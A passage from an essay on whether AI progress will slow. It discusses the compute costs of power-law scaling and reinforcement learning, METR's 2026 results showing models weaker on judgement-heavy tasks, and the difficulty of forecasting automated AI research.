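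The main argument for a slowdown is cost. Under a power law, each equal percentage cut in the loss needs ten times as much computing as the one before, and budgets cannot grow tenfold indefinitely. Reinforcement learning has been a cheap way around this, but it may not stay cheap. If it takes up 1 per cent of a training budget, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total cost, but the next hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. If recent progress came from the cheap increases, the horizon's doubling time could return to seven months or longer, even if nothing else slowed progress.

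Reinforcement learning also works best when a computer can check the answer. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

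Low scores on a new test are weaker evidence of a limit than they look, because designers often choose problems that current systems fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12 per cent on a test of eleven valuable fields, including law, biology and chip design. Models have started with lower scores on other tests and improved quickly.

METR's result on designing tests is harder to interpret because forecasters cannot fit a trend to a score of zero. They do not know whether the next model could produce useful designs or whether that will take many more models. Anyone who expects AI systems to take over a researcher's whole job by 2028 has to assume that this kind of judgement will improve about as fast as programming has, and no series of measurements is yet long enough to test that assumption.
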